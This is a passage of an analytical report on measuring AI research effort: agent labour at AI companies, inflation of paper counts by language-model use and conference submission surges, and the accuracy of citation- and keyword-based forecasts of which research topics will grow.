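Running time includes time spent on useless work, so the share of delegated tasks that agents complete is a better sign of useful work. Without anyone stepping in, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. However, the mix of tasks changed over the period. If researchers learned not to delegate tasks at which agents usually failed, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved.

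Headcounts now understate research effort and its growth because they leave out the work of AI agents. Suppose a company has 100 researchers throughout the year, while its agents go from doing 52 agent workdays of work a day to 570. If one agent workday is worth a tenth of a human workday, total labour rises from about 105 researcher-equivalents to 157, or by 49%. If it is worth a fiftieth, total labour rises by only 10%.

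Nobody has measured the right weight. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up to have frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. Taken literally, this means that 60 people with agents would produce at least as much as 100 without them, or at least two thirds more per person. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, and OpenAI's report also includes staff complaints about agents' poor research judgment.

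To look for an effect of AI on research results, METR estimated how quickly Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks. The rate was 1.9 times the historical one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance explains about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the historical one. But the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. METR also had no comparison group of researchers working without AI. These results make it likely that agents contribute real research effort at Anthropic, but they are too uncertain to show how many human researchers that effort equals.

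The right conversion rate probably also differs between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs its models. A robotics team that waits for physical experiments may gain less from agents than a team that works entirely in software. OpenAI already classifies its agents' output by type of work, such as design, coding and analysis. If it and other companies also classified their agents' output by subject and published the results, forecasters could see which sub-fields are gaining the most AI labour.

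## Why the number of papers per researcher changes

Even where researchers publish everything they do, a paper count tracks effort only if each paper takes about the same amount of work. When that changes, the correction is a division:

growth factor of effort = growth factor of papers ÷ growth factor of papers per researcher

If a sub-field's papers double while output per researcher rises by 40%, effort has grown by about 43% (2 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.43). An analyst who assumed constant output per researcher would report growth of 100%. Output per researcher is hard to measure, and language models have probably been raising it since late 2022.

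### Language models and individual output

The best-known estimate of how researchers' output changes when they adopt language models comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences and law). They used the same word-frequency method as Qian and colleagues to detect language-model help in abstracts. They dated each author's adoption from the first flagged abstract, then compared adopters' output before and after with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts. Adoption was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The team excluded core AI subjects so that the AI boom would not distort the result, so the study gives no estimate for AI researchers.

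In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) objected that this method can find a rise where there is none. The month before adoption cannot contain a flagged paper, so it tends to be a month with fewer papers. If an author posts one paper a month on average, at random, and a detector flags 20% of papers, months without a flagged paper contain 0.8 papers on average. A return to the normal rate of 1 then looks like a 25% increase. Renault and colleagues also repeated the analysis with meaningless flags. On a logarithmic scale, the rise was 0.36 with the detector, 0.37 with ordinary words such as "data", and 0.30 with random flags.

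In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the original team accepted that the bias exists but found that it explains only part of the increase. Flagging more papers produces a larger false rise, and the random flags had marked up to 30% of papers, while the detector marked about 15%. The team then tried comparisons that avoid the bias or adjust for it.

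| Comparison | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Original study, arXiv | 36% |
| Excess over random flags at the detector's own rate | 13–20% |
| Adopters' output in early 2022 and early 2024 | 17–25% |
| Future adopters added to the comparison group | 7% |

The 7% estimate is probably too low, because some authors in the comparison group later started using language models. The 17–25% estimate may include a general rise in output over those two years. None of the comparisons shows that language models caused the increase, since people may start using them just as they become more productive for other reasons. Still, for the models of 2023 and early 2024, a gain of 7% to 25% is easier to defend than 36%.

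Newer models may have larger effects. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025, revised October 2026) followed the peer-reviewed articles of 107,418 social scientists up to 2025. Some authors' titles and abstracts had come to contain more words typical of language models. These authors published 19% more than matched colleagues in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. Authors must publish after 2022 to show this change, so the comparison may again favour people whose output was already rising.

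All these figures describe only researchers who use language models. If half of the researchers in a sub-field use them and write 20% more papers, average output rises by only 10%. If the number of papers doubled, dividing by 1.10 would then imply that effort had grown by 82%. Assuming that everyone gained as much as the social scientists in 2025 would mean dividing by 1.72, which gives growth of only 16%.

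It has become harder to tell good papers from bad, though the extra papers are not clearly worse. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers without signs of language model use, but a lower chance for papers with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR showed the same reversal. Filimonovic and colleagues found that the average prestige of the journals researchers published in rose by about 1%. Each researcher's best placement in a year improved by 5% and the worst fell by 3%, although publishing more papers would by itself widen that range.

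### A flood of submissions

Submissions to AI conferences have grown faster than most of these estimates of individual output. The NeurIPS figures come from *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025), *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) and Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*. The ICLR figures come from the ICLR (2026) fact sheet.

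| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 25% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | 7,896 | 26% |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 32% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,357 | 27% |

AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026 and reviewed roughly 23,000, almost twice as many as the year before. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) estimates that about 40,500 papers were under review for ICLR 2027, up 115% from the previous year, after four years of annual growth between 43% and 65%. The trend from 2023 to 2026 would have produced about 28,900. The number of machine learning researchers almost certainly did not double in a year.

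Submissions also overstate the number of papers, because authors resubmit rejected work. If they resubmit every rejected paper until a conference accepts it, 1,000 new papers per round lead to 3,125 submissions per round at an acceptance rate of 32% and 3,704 at 27%, a 19% rise with no increase in new papers.

Text written by language models explains only part of the growth. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), an analysis of the ICLR 2026 submissions classed 9% as more than half AI-written and 61% as mostly or entirely human-written. The 9% is about 1,760 papers, while submissions rose by 7,922. However, detectors make mistakes and cannot show whether a language model wrote the code or ran the experiments.

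In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers, in response to a similar surge in submissions, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. This lowers the paper count for any sub-field that produces many review articles, even if its researchers work as much as before. An analyst measuring a trend across that date should exclude both types of paper from the whole period.

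### More authors or more papers each

ICML 2026 had 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors, or about one submission for every three authors, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). An analyst would need the same ratio for earlier years to tell whether growth in submissions comes from more authors or from more papers per author.

ICLR's explanation of its submission policies for 2027 gives some indirect evidence. It reports that about 20% of the 2026 submissions, some 3,900 papers, had no author qualified to review for the conference. Such teams account for at most about half of the increase in submissions from the year before. About 40% of these papers had an author who had submitted more than one of them, so some newcomers were also submitting several papers each. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR authors submitted more than 20 papers.

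Mathematics offers the clearest separation between growth in the number of authors and growth in papers per author. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compares arXiv papers from January to August 2026 with those from the same months of 2025. Mathematics papers rose by 33.5%. The number of authors with at least five papers rose by 81.6%, and their share of all active authors rose from 2.45% to 3.80%. These figures imply that the number of active authors grew by about 17%, so papers per active author rose by about 14% (1.335 ÷ 1.17). On a logarithmic scale, additional authors account for slightly more than half of the growth in papers.

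Nee and colleagues also used a weighted mix of other arXiv sections that had tracked mathematics closely until 2025 to estimate how many mathematics papers to expect in 2026. The actual number was 12% higher. No comparable gap appeared in 2023 or 2024, so the increase is more consistent with models becoming useful for mathematics itself than with the arrival of ChatGPT. Nee and colleagues identified authors by the exact name on each paper, so they counted people who share a name as one author and anyone who publishes under different versions of their name as several.

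### Splitting, long author lists and fashionable labels

Researchers could raise their paper counts long before language models by splitting their work. A team that tests one method on images, video and robots can write one paper or three. Splitting helps their careers when employers and funders count papers, and ICLR's organisers acknowledge that institutions use acceptances to decide who gets jobs, tenure, grants and computing power. They also write that competition for jobs now pushes both newcomers and established researchers to use AI tools to write more papers.

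Longer author lists raise the number of papers credited to each person without adding papers. If five people each write one paper alone and then start putting all five names on every paper, each of them goes from one paper to five, although the group still produces five. Fanelli and Larivière (2016), cited by Filimonovic and colleagues, found that individual publication rates had been largely stable over time after adjusting for coauthorship. Author lists in AI have kept growing since then. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* reports that this growth sped up after 2022 in computer science papers from Asia.

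Paper mills add papers with almost no research behind them. If these papers went from 1% to 5% of a database while the number of genuine papers stayed the same, the total would rise by 4%. The effect could be much larger in a narrow topic that mills favour, and is probably smaller at selective conferences.

Adopting a fashionable label moves papers between sub-fields without adding new ones. A researcher who has always worked on planning may describe their next paper or grant proposal as research on "agents" because reviewers seem to want it. Sokolov and Kogan found that the share of abstracts mentioning coding agents or agent memory more than doubled between ICLR in April 2026 and NeurIPS in December, while the share mentioning chain-of-thought reasoning fell by about 40%. Some of the change may be in wording alone, although people do change topics quickly and the two conferences attract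 somewhat different work. Bibliographic coupling can help to distinguish relabelling from a change of topic, because a relabelled project tends to keep citing the same earlier papers.

### Shares and unequal inflation

When researchers publish more papers each, sub-fields' shares of papers stay the same only if output rises by the same percentage in every sub-field. Suppose two sub-fields each publish 500 papers and their research effort stays constant. If output per researcher rises by 40% in one and 10% in the other, they publish 700 and 550 papers, and the first appears to grow from 50% to 56% of research.

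There is good evidence that the use of language models differs between subjects. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) analysed 1.1 million papers up to September 2024 and found that signs of language models were most common in computer science and less common in mathematics. They were also more common in crowded research areas, in shorter papers and among authors who posted papers often. If the same holds within AI, paper counts have been inflated most in the most popular sub-fields, and those sub-fields' shares of papers overstate their growth.

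But word use is a poor guide to how much output has risen. Vocabulary changed least in mathematics, which then had the most unusual jump in papers of any arXiv section that Nee and colleagues could compare. Mathematicians may have gained more from help with proofs than with writing. Sub-fields of AI also differ in how much they rely on proofs. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) classifies 55% of ICLR's learning-theory submissions as based on proofs, compared with 3% of those on datasets and benchmarks.

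Differences in where authors work probably matter less. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that using a language model raised authors' output on arXiv by 43% for those with Asian names at Asian institutions and 24% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. China accounts for 35% of vision papers and 18% of language papers in ETO's data. Even if every author used a language model, and output rose by 43% in China and only 24% elsewhere, vision papers would rise by 30% and language papers by 27%, which would change the ratio between the two sub-fields by less than 3%.

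The bias could be larger for robotics, because language models cannot speed up physical experiments. If output per researcher stayed level in robotics and rose by 20% in the rest of AI, robotics would lose about 15% of its share with no change in effort. This cannot explain the fall in its share between 2017 and 2022, nearly all of which came before ChatGPT, but it might explain some of the fall since. Nobody has estimated the gain in output for each AI sub-field, so small changes in share after 2022 are weak evidence that effort has moved.

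### Better ways to count

Counting unique authors instead of papers removes the effect of splitting work into more papers, since a person with three papers still counts once. The count can still be inflated when people publish more often, because they are more likely to appear in any given year. For example, if researchers publish at random times and average one paper every two years, each appears in 39% of years. If their output rises by 40%, each appears in 50% of years, so the count of active authors rises by 28% although nobody has joined. Counting everyone who published within three years reduces this error to 13%.

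A count of unique authors also includes people who did very little. ICLR's organisers warn that their limit on papers without a qualified reviewer gives senior researchers a reason to offer "gift authorships" on work they had no part in. Team size also varies by topic. At NeurIPS 2026, 21% of papers on AI agents had ten or more authors, compared with 7% of all papers, so counting authors instead of papers would make research on agents look larger relative to other topics.

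Fractional counting stops long author lists from inflating each person's output, but a sub-field's fractional total still doubles if the same people write twice as many papers.

Counting only papers above a fixed quality threshold would help if the extra papers were mostly weak, but it cannot correct for researchers who write good papers faster. The usual threshold, acceptance at a top conference, is not fixed. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of submissions in both 2025 and 2026, so accepted papers rose by 49% when submissions rose by 42%. A conference with a fixed number of places would show no growth however much effort increased. Filimonovic and colleagues used a steadier standard by holding each journal's prestige score at its 2019 value, but they still found that authors who used language models published more in the top 5% of journals as well as in the rest.

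Experts could instead read random samples of papers from different years and judge how much work each contains, using one written standard. This is the only one of these methods that assesses the amount of work per paper directly. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* allows two hours for a proper review, so having two experts each read 200 papers from each of two years would take 1,600 hours in total, less than one person's working year. If 30% of the 200 papers from a year were judged to be thin extensions of earlier work, that estimate would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Readers will disagree about what counts as thin, and they cannot see how much of the work an AI system did, so it would help to ask the researchers how many months they spent on each sampled paper.

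## Forecasting which research topics will grow

Forecasts of paper counts help show where researchers are likely to be working in a few years, though they can't measure research effort any better than the counts themselves do. Unlike many predictions about AI, they are easy to score. Analysts usually back-test them by making a forecast from old data only and comparing it with what happened next.

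### The FUSE standard

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). Several teams tried to identify emerging topics two to five years ahead, using papers and patents in English and Chinese. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020), co-written by the programme's founding manager, describes the work. The hardest problem was deciding how to measure success. A few extra papers could distort the growth rate of a small topic, and information from after the forecast date leaked into the teams' training data.

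FUSE eventually settled on a target for systems that rank technical terms. According to the preprint by Klavans and colleagues, a system would be minimally useful to an analyst if 33% of its top-ranked terms became prominent (33% precision) and its top-ranked terms included half of all the terms that became prominent (50% recall).

The Critical Success Index (CSI), which comes from weather forecasting, combines the two:

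CSI = correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false alarms + missed events)

Suppose 100 terms become prominent. At 50% recall, the system flags 50 and misses 50. At a precision of one third, it flags 150 terms in total, so 100 are false alarms. The critical success index (CSI) is 50 ÷ (50 + 100 + 50) = 25%. The index ignores the terms that the system correctly left unflagged, because counting them would make almost any forecast of a rare event look accurate.

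The published paper justifies the 25% target by comparing it with forecasts of major storms three days ahead, which it says are about as accurate. The preprint describes 25% as somewhat higher than storm forecasters commonly achieve. The target reflects a judgement about what analysts would find useful, not a known limit on what is predictable. Murdick and Klavans report that no team fully met the programme's accuracy requirements before it ended in 2017.

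### Four signs of growth

Klavans and colleagues then tried to meet the standard across all of science. They used two citation maps of the Scopus database, each of which divides about 40 million papers into roughly 100,000 research clusters. The older map used data up to 2012 and the newer one data up to 2018. For each cluster, they predicted whether it would have "exceptional growth" over the next three years:

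annual growth = (share in target year ÷ share in peak year)^(1 ÷ years between them) − 1

A cluster's growth is exceptional if its share of all papers grows by more than 8% a year from its peak year to three years after the forecast. The peak year is the year with the cluster's highest share up to the time of the forecast. Measuring from the peak prevents a cluster from qualifying just by recovering from a dip. One cluster peaked in 2012 and then shrank. Its share grew by 14.8% a year from 2014 to 2017 but by only 6.3% a year from 2012 to 2017, so it did not qualify.

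Klavans and colleagues derived the 8% threshold from the 10% revenue growth that business analysts traditionally use to identify promising markets, subtracting about 2% for the average growth of publications. A cluster at its peak therefore needs to raise its share by 26% in three years (1.08³ = 1.26). ETO's count of AI articles grew by about 17% a year between 2017 and 2022, so an AI cluster that only kept pace with the field would probably have qualified.

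Klavans and colleagues tested ten indicators and kept four:

- **Paper vitality** (weight 0.473) is the average of 1 ÷ (age + 1) over the cluster's papers from the past ten years, so it is high when most of them are recent.
- **Stage** (0.292) is 1 ÷ (years since the peak + 1). It equals 1 if the cluster is at its highest share so far.
- **Top-journal papers** (0.113) is based on the number of papers in the 250 journals with the highest citation scores.
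- **Change in reference vitality** (0.100) compares how recent the cluster's references are with its own record over ten years. A rise suggests that researchers are building on new discoveries.

Each indicator is standardised, so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The score is their weighted sum. In 2014, for example, a cluster on software-defined networks had values of 5.03, 3.47, 3.12 and 0.54, in the order above. Its score was 0.473 × 5.03 + 0.292 × 3.47 + 0.113 × 3.12 + 0.100 × 0.54 = 3.80, the highest in computing. Its share then grew by 45.9% a year.

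Momentum provides most of the predictive power. In 2013, 5,397 clusters with at least 20 papers were at their highest share so far, and 18% of them went on to exceptional growth, compared with 0.6% of clusters that had peaked three years earlier. Predicting exceptional growth for all 5,397 would have correctly identified 967 of the 1,177 clusters that achieved it, for a CSI of 17%. The four indicators together scored above 25% for the same year, so they improve on this simple rule.

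### Results by field

The table gives results for forecasts from 2014 on the older map, limited to clusters with at least 20 papers that year. The CSI can be calculated from precision and recall.

| Field | Clusters | Grew exceptionally | Precision | Recall | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 2,451 | 139 | 46% | 68% | 38% |
| Computing | 3,261 | 172 | 43% | 65% | 35% |
| Biochemistry | 2,685 | 98 | 42% | 62% | 34% |
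| Medicine | 5,466 | 113 | 35% | 51% | 26% |
| Basic physics | 877 | 10 | 36% | 50% | 26% |
| Engineering | 2,907 | 163 | 34% | 50% | 25% |
| Infectious disease | 971 | 21 | 31% | 43% | 22% |
| Sustainability | 3,618 | 134 | 31% | 46% | 22% |
| Politics, law and economics | 4,473 | 155 | 20% | 30% | 13% |

Six of the nine fields met the FUSE standard. Within computing, computer vision and language, the discipline closest to AI, did especially well, with 51% precision and 77% recall. Eight of the ten highest-scoring computing clusters grew exceptionally, including those on the internet of things and wireless charging for electric vehicles. The other two, on monitoring household appliances and the energy efficiency of mobile networks, fell far short of exceptional growth.

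These scores depend on leaving out small clusters. When Klavans and colleagues included them, neither map reached 25% in any year. A cluster with five papers needs only seven papers three years later to count as exceptional, so chance matters much more.

The test also used some hindsight. Klavans and colleagues set the number of forecasts at 1.5 times the number of clusters that actually grew exceptionally, a number that a forecaster in 2014 could not have known. At that ratio, any ranking with 50% recall necessarily has 33% precision. They also estimated the weights from forecasts made in 2013 and 2014, so the 2014 results are not a fully independent test. This second problem is probably minor, because they estimated only four weights from more than 160,000 forecasts, and data from other years gave broadly similar weights.

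### When later citations shape the clusters

A subtler form of hindsight affects the newer map. It clusters papers by direct citations, including those made after the forecast date. For papers from 2010, for example, the clustering program used 69 million references to other work and 39 million citations from later papers. If a topic grows quickly, citations from its many later papers can lead the program to group scattered early papers into a cluster that nobody could have seen at the time.

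Klavans and colleagues estimate that less than 1% of papers would change clusters each year as citations accumulate, but they did not measure the effect on the forecasts. The 2014 forecasts in the table avoid the leak because the team added papers from 2013 onwards to the older map using only their references or text. For computing, the CSI is about 41% on the newer map and 35% on the older one. Some of that gain could come from the leak and some from a better clustering algorithm.

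The leak may also create false positives. Of the newer map's ten highest-scoring computing clusters for 2014, the five largest all grew exceptionally, but only one of the five smallest did. One of the small clusters had no clear topic, and its share fell by 77% a year. Klavans and colleagues suspect that the algorithm produces too many small clusters when it can use later citations.

In the same paper they published real forecasts from 2018 data, which they planned to score once the 2021 data were complete. The top ten AI clusters included generative adversarial networks, image captioning, few-shot learning and word embedding. Scoring can be difficult because clusters can split, as one on generative adversarial networks did on Murdick and Klavans's maps. Fair scoring would require deciding in advance whether papers in the successor clusters count.

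*Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"* (Boyack and Klavans, 2022) provides a larger test set with 81 indicators for 20,747 clusters. Murdick and Klavans say this line of work has met the FUSE benchmarks in most fields, and better maps have helped more than better indicators.

### Weaker results on a larger database

Rahkovsky and colleagues used the same method on CSET's merged collection of papers from four databases. They ran back-tests for 2014–2017, 2015–2018 and 2016–2019, and repeated each one on nine maps that differed only in the random starting point of the clustering algorithm. The average CSI was 0.17 for all clusters and 0.19 for AI clusters, both below the FUSE standard.

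If the number of flagged clusters equals the number that grow, precision and recall are the same, and a CSI of 0.17 means that 29% of the flagged clusters grow. For AI clusters, a CSI of 0.19 means that 32% do.

The results for all of science barely changed from map to map, ranging from 0.16 to 0.19. The results for AI ranged from 0.08 to 0.43, meaning that between 15% and 60% of alarms were correct. They varied mainly because each map divided the AI literature differently, so a different set of clusters counted as AI. An analyst who ran the algorithm only once could have concluded that AI research was either highly predictable or almost unpredictable, depending on the map.

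Rahkovsky and colleagues attribute the lower overall accuracy to their data. Matching references across four databases misses many citation links, which makes clusters less distinct. They also seem to have changed one indicator. Klavans and colleagues estimated the weight of 0.100 for the change in how recent a cluster's references are, but Rahkovsky and colleagues applied it to how recent the citations to its papers are. The weight is small, so this probably explains little of the difference. Their score of 0.17 is no better than the score on the Scopus data from simply flagging every cluster at its peak.

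A forecast based on 2020 data predicted extreme growth between May 2020 and May 2023 for 161 of 600 AI clusters (27%), compared with only 3.6% of eligible clusters in all of science. Much of the forecast is therefore a prediction that AI would keep growing. To find out which parts of AI will grow faster than others, an analyst would need to measure each cluster's share of AI papers instead of its share of all papers.

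Nearly half of the 161 clusters were in computer vision, and about 12% each were in language processing and robotics. Language did not stand out in the list, although research on large language models was about to surge. But two of the five highest-ranked language clusters, on text completion and neural conversation models, covered problems for which large language models soon became the dominant approach.

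Nobody seems to have published how many of the 161 forecasts came true, although the outcomes should have been visible in the data by late October 2023. If the forecasts were as accurate as the AI back-tests, and the number of clusters that grew equaled the number the team flagged, about 50 were right. Scoring them now would mean assigning later papers to the 2020 clusters, because the Emerging Technology Observatory redefined its clusters in 2025, using text similarity as well as citations.

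The Observatory still forecasts growth in its Map of Science, flagging about 5% of clusters. Its documentation describes the 2021 model and points to that model's back-tests, which used different clusters. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* announces a new classifier with improved predictions.

Forecast growth and past growth are easy to confuse on such maps. An analysis by CSET counted 597 AI-related clusters with forecast extreme growth and 4,124 that had grown by at least 8% a year over the previous three years. The historical figure is a simple average growth rate, while the forecast concerns share, measured from the peak. Across all of science, more than 50,000 clusters passed the historical test, so it is much easier to pass. The gap between the two counts therefore doesn't mean that CSET expected most of the 4,124 clusters to stop growing.

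### Sudden rises at AI conferences

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (June 2026), Khanbayov and Kurban followed keywords instead of citation clusters, using 80,814 main-track papers from five conferences (ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) between 2017 and 2025. They argue that major topics often stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three years.

Language models are the main example. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 did in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise, rose from 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew more steadily, from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

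The contrast is clearer in shares of papers, because the five conferences grew from 2,445 accepted papers in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025. Reinforcement learning's share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1% over that period, so nearly all of its steady growth came from the growth of the conferences. Language models rose from under 4% in 2022 to 19% in 2025. Diffusion models rose from 1.5% in 2022 to 11.8% in 2024, then slipped to 10.6%, even though the number of diffusion papers was still rising.

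Khanbayov and Kurban looked for warning signs that appear before a surge. A topic passes if it meets four criteria:

1. It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
2. Its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
3. It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
4. It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

They set the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021 and applied them to 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022. They then checked which of these topics at least tripled their 2022 paper count in any year from 2023 to 2025.

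| | Surged | Did not surge |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

Precision was 27% (19 of the 71 flagged topics surged) and recall was 63% (19 of the 30 surges were flagged), while 13.5% of all topics surged. The CSI is 19 ÷ (19 + 52 + 11), or about 23%. Flagging 71 topics at random would have caught between nine and ten surges on average, so the criteria did about twice as well as chance. But the sample is small, and even if the topics were independent, the true precision could be anywhere from about 18% to 38%.

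### How strong is the warning signal?

The definition of a surge is weak because the conferences themselves grew. They accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, about 2.27 times as many. A topic that tripled its count over that period therefore raised its share of papers only 1.3-fold, or by about 10% a year. That is close to the 8% that Klavans and colleagues require, and far below the growth of language models.

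The cut-off also separates topics with similar records. The criteria flagged federated learning and causal inference, which count as false alarms because they peaked at 2.5 times their 2022 counts. At 3 times, they would have counted as successes. Under a stricter rule that a topic's share must triple, a topic would have needed 6.8 times its 2022 count by 2025. Diffusion models would still pass easily, but two of the missed surges, generative models (4.8-fold) and interpretability (4.4-fold), would no longer count as surges if they peaked in 2025.

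More seriously, the test was not fully independent of the design of the criteria. Khanbayov and Kurban developed the criteria by studying transformers, diffusion models, large language models and two methods for representing three-dimensional scenes, and they acknowledge tuning the criteria on these cases. Several of these topics surged during the test period. Setting the thresholds from early data alone does not remove this hindsight, because the choice of what to measure already reflected how the topics had grown.

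The paper does not list all 19 successes, but if three of them, for example, were topics that had inspired the criteria, removing them would lower the precision to 24% and the CSI to 20%. One surge could also count as two successes, because the paper's ranking has separate entries for "large language model" and "large language models", and for "diffusion model" and "diffusion models".

Interpretability failed the requirement that a topic be new because the term was in use before 2020, although work on it was growing quickly. The criteria will tend to miss older subjects that revive, and they can classify an old subject as new because its name is new. "Reasoning", for example, appears in the data as a topic that began in 2024, but AI researchers have worked on it since the field began.

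### The candidates for 2026 to 2028

In the 2025 data, 126 topics met all four criteria. If the precision of 27% held, about 34 of them would surge. Khanbayov and Kurban highlight these as the strongest candidates:

| Topic | Papers, 2024 | Papers, 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal language models | 12 | 67 | 5.6× |
| Reasoning | 47 | 216 | 4.6× |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 22 | 97 | 4.4× |
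| Language-model agents | 12 | 51 | 4.3× |
| Video generation | 20 | 84 | 4.2× |
| World models | 10 | 40 | 4.0× |
| Flow matching | 30 | 118 | 3.9× |
| State space models | 11 | 42 | 3.8× |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 27 | 100 | 3.7× |
| Scaling laws | 19 | 63 | 3.3× |

They also predict that reasoning could reach 500 papers a year by 2026 or 2027, and that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a trained model, could reach 300 to 500 by 2027.

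The first evidence from 2026 is mixed. Sokolov and Kogan found that a growing share of abstracts mention coding agents or agent memory, which fits the forecast for agents. They also found that a falling share mention chain-of-thought. This is a bad sign for the reasoning forecast but doesn't refute it, because chain-of-thought is only one approach to reasoning. Khanbayov and Kurban have released their code and topic labels, so other researchers can repeat the count on the 2026 proceedings.

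Whoever scores these forecasts should use each topic's share of accepted papers rather than its paper count. ICLR and NeurIPS together accepted about 47% more papers in 2026 than in 2025. If all five conferences grew at that rate for three years, they would accept 3.2 times as many papers in 2028 as in 2025. A topic with a constant share would then triple its count, and the forecasts would look accurate even if the warning signs had no predictive value.

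### Comparing the scores

| Forecasts | Share of topics that grew | Precision | Recall | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSE target | – | 33% | 50% | 25% |
| Klavans and colleagues, computing | 5% | 43% | 65% | 35% |
| Klavans and colleagues, vision and language | 8% | 51% | 77% | 44% |
| Flagging every cluster at its peak | 4% | 18% | 82% | 17% |
| Rahkovsky and colleagues, all science | – | – | – | 17% |
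| Rahkovsky and colleagues, AI | – | – | – | 19% |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | 13.5% | 27% | 63% | 23% |

The CSI does not rank these methods fairly, because a high score is easier to get when more topics grow. The baseline is the CSI from flagging every topic, which equals the share that grew. Khanbayov and Kurban's criteria score 1.7 times their baseline of 13.5%, while Klavans and colleagues' indicators score more than six times their baseline of 5% in computing. Khanbayov and Kurban's 23% is therefore a much weaker result than Klavans and colleagues' 35%, even though it is close to the FUSE target.

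The 44% for vision and language is the most encouraging figure for AI, but it is based on 43 clusters that grew and a single forecast year. Rahkovsky and colleagues' AI results, which cover 27 maps and three periods, are much lower on average. It is reasonable to expect between a quarter and a half of the topics flagged in a new set of AI forecasts to grow as predicted. That is accurate enough to help an analyst decide which topics to read about, but not accurate enough to treat any single forecast as likely to come true.

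Klavans and colleagues think three to four years is the best range for such forecasts. Publication delays blur forecasts shorter than two years, and beyond five years the structure of research changes too much. Their indicators are also of little use for predicting when a growing cluster will stall. For that, the team suggests tracking when researchers stop entering a community and when they start to leave, neither of which their indicators measured.

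### Predicting shares and new combinations

Other forecasters predict how much a topic will grow rather than whether it will pass a threshold. *What's next?* (Ofer, Kaufman and Linial, 2023) used the PubMed database to predict the share of publications on each of 125 mostly biomedical topics five years ahead. Its models used each topic's past share, its patents, its ratio of review articles to original research and an embedding of its name.

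A topic's share is easy to predict because it has a correlation of 0.95 with its share five years earlier, but changes in share are harder to predict. In 88% of cases, the models correctly predicted whether a topic would rise or fall, compared with a baseline of 70%, which was high because most of the topics rose. Declining topics tended to have an excess of review articles, which could be worth testing as a sign of decline in AI topics.

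Hindsight may have improved these results too. Ofer and colleagues took some of their topics from a Wikipedia list of emerging technologies, which favours topics that had already succeeded. The embeddings came from a language model trained on general text, some of which could have been written after many of the forecast dates. If so, the embedding of the name "CRISPR" alone could contain information about the topic's later importance. Any back-test that uses a modern language model carries the same risk.

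Krenn and colleagues address the more detailed question of whether two concepts that no paper has yet combined will appear together in a future one. They treat concepts from AI papers as points in a network and link two concepts when a paper mentions both. A program then ranks the unlinked pairs by how likely they are to become linked. Pairs that share many neighbours are natural candidates, much as two people with many mutual friends are likely to meet.

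Researchers usually score such rankings by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen pair that later became linked ranks above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC can be high even when few of the top predictions are right. If 1,000 of a million unlinked pairs will become linked, a method with an AUC of 0.9 might correctly flag 300 of them and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 pairs. Only about 3% of the pairs it flagged would become linked, and its CSI would also be about 3%. An AUC therefore cannot be compared with the CSI scores above.

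### Forecasts of attention, not capability

Like predicted citations, all of these forecasts are about papers or attention, not what AI systems will be able to do. A predicted new link between two concepts is a forecast that someone will write about them together, whether or not the combination works.

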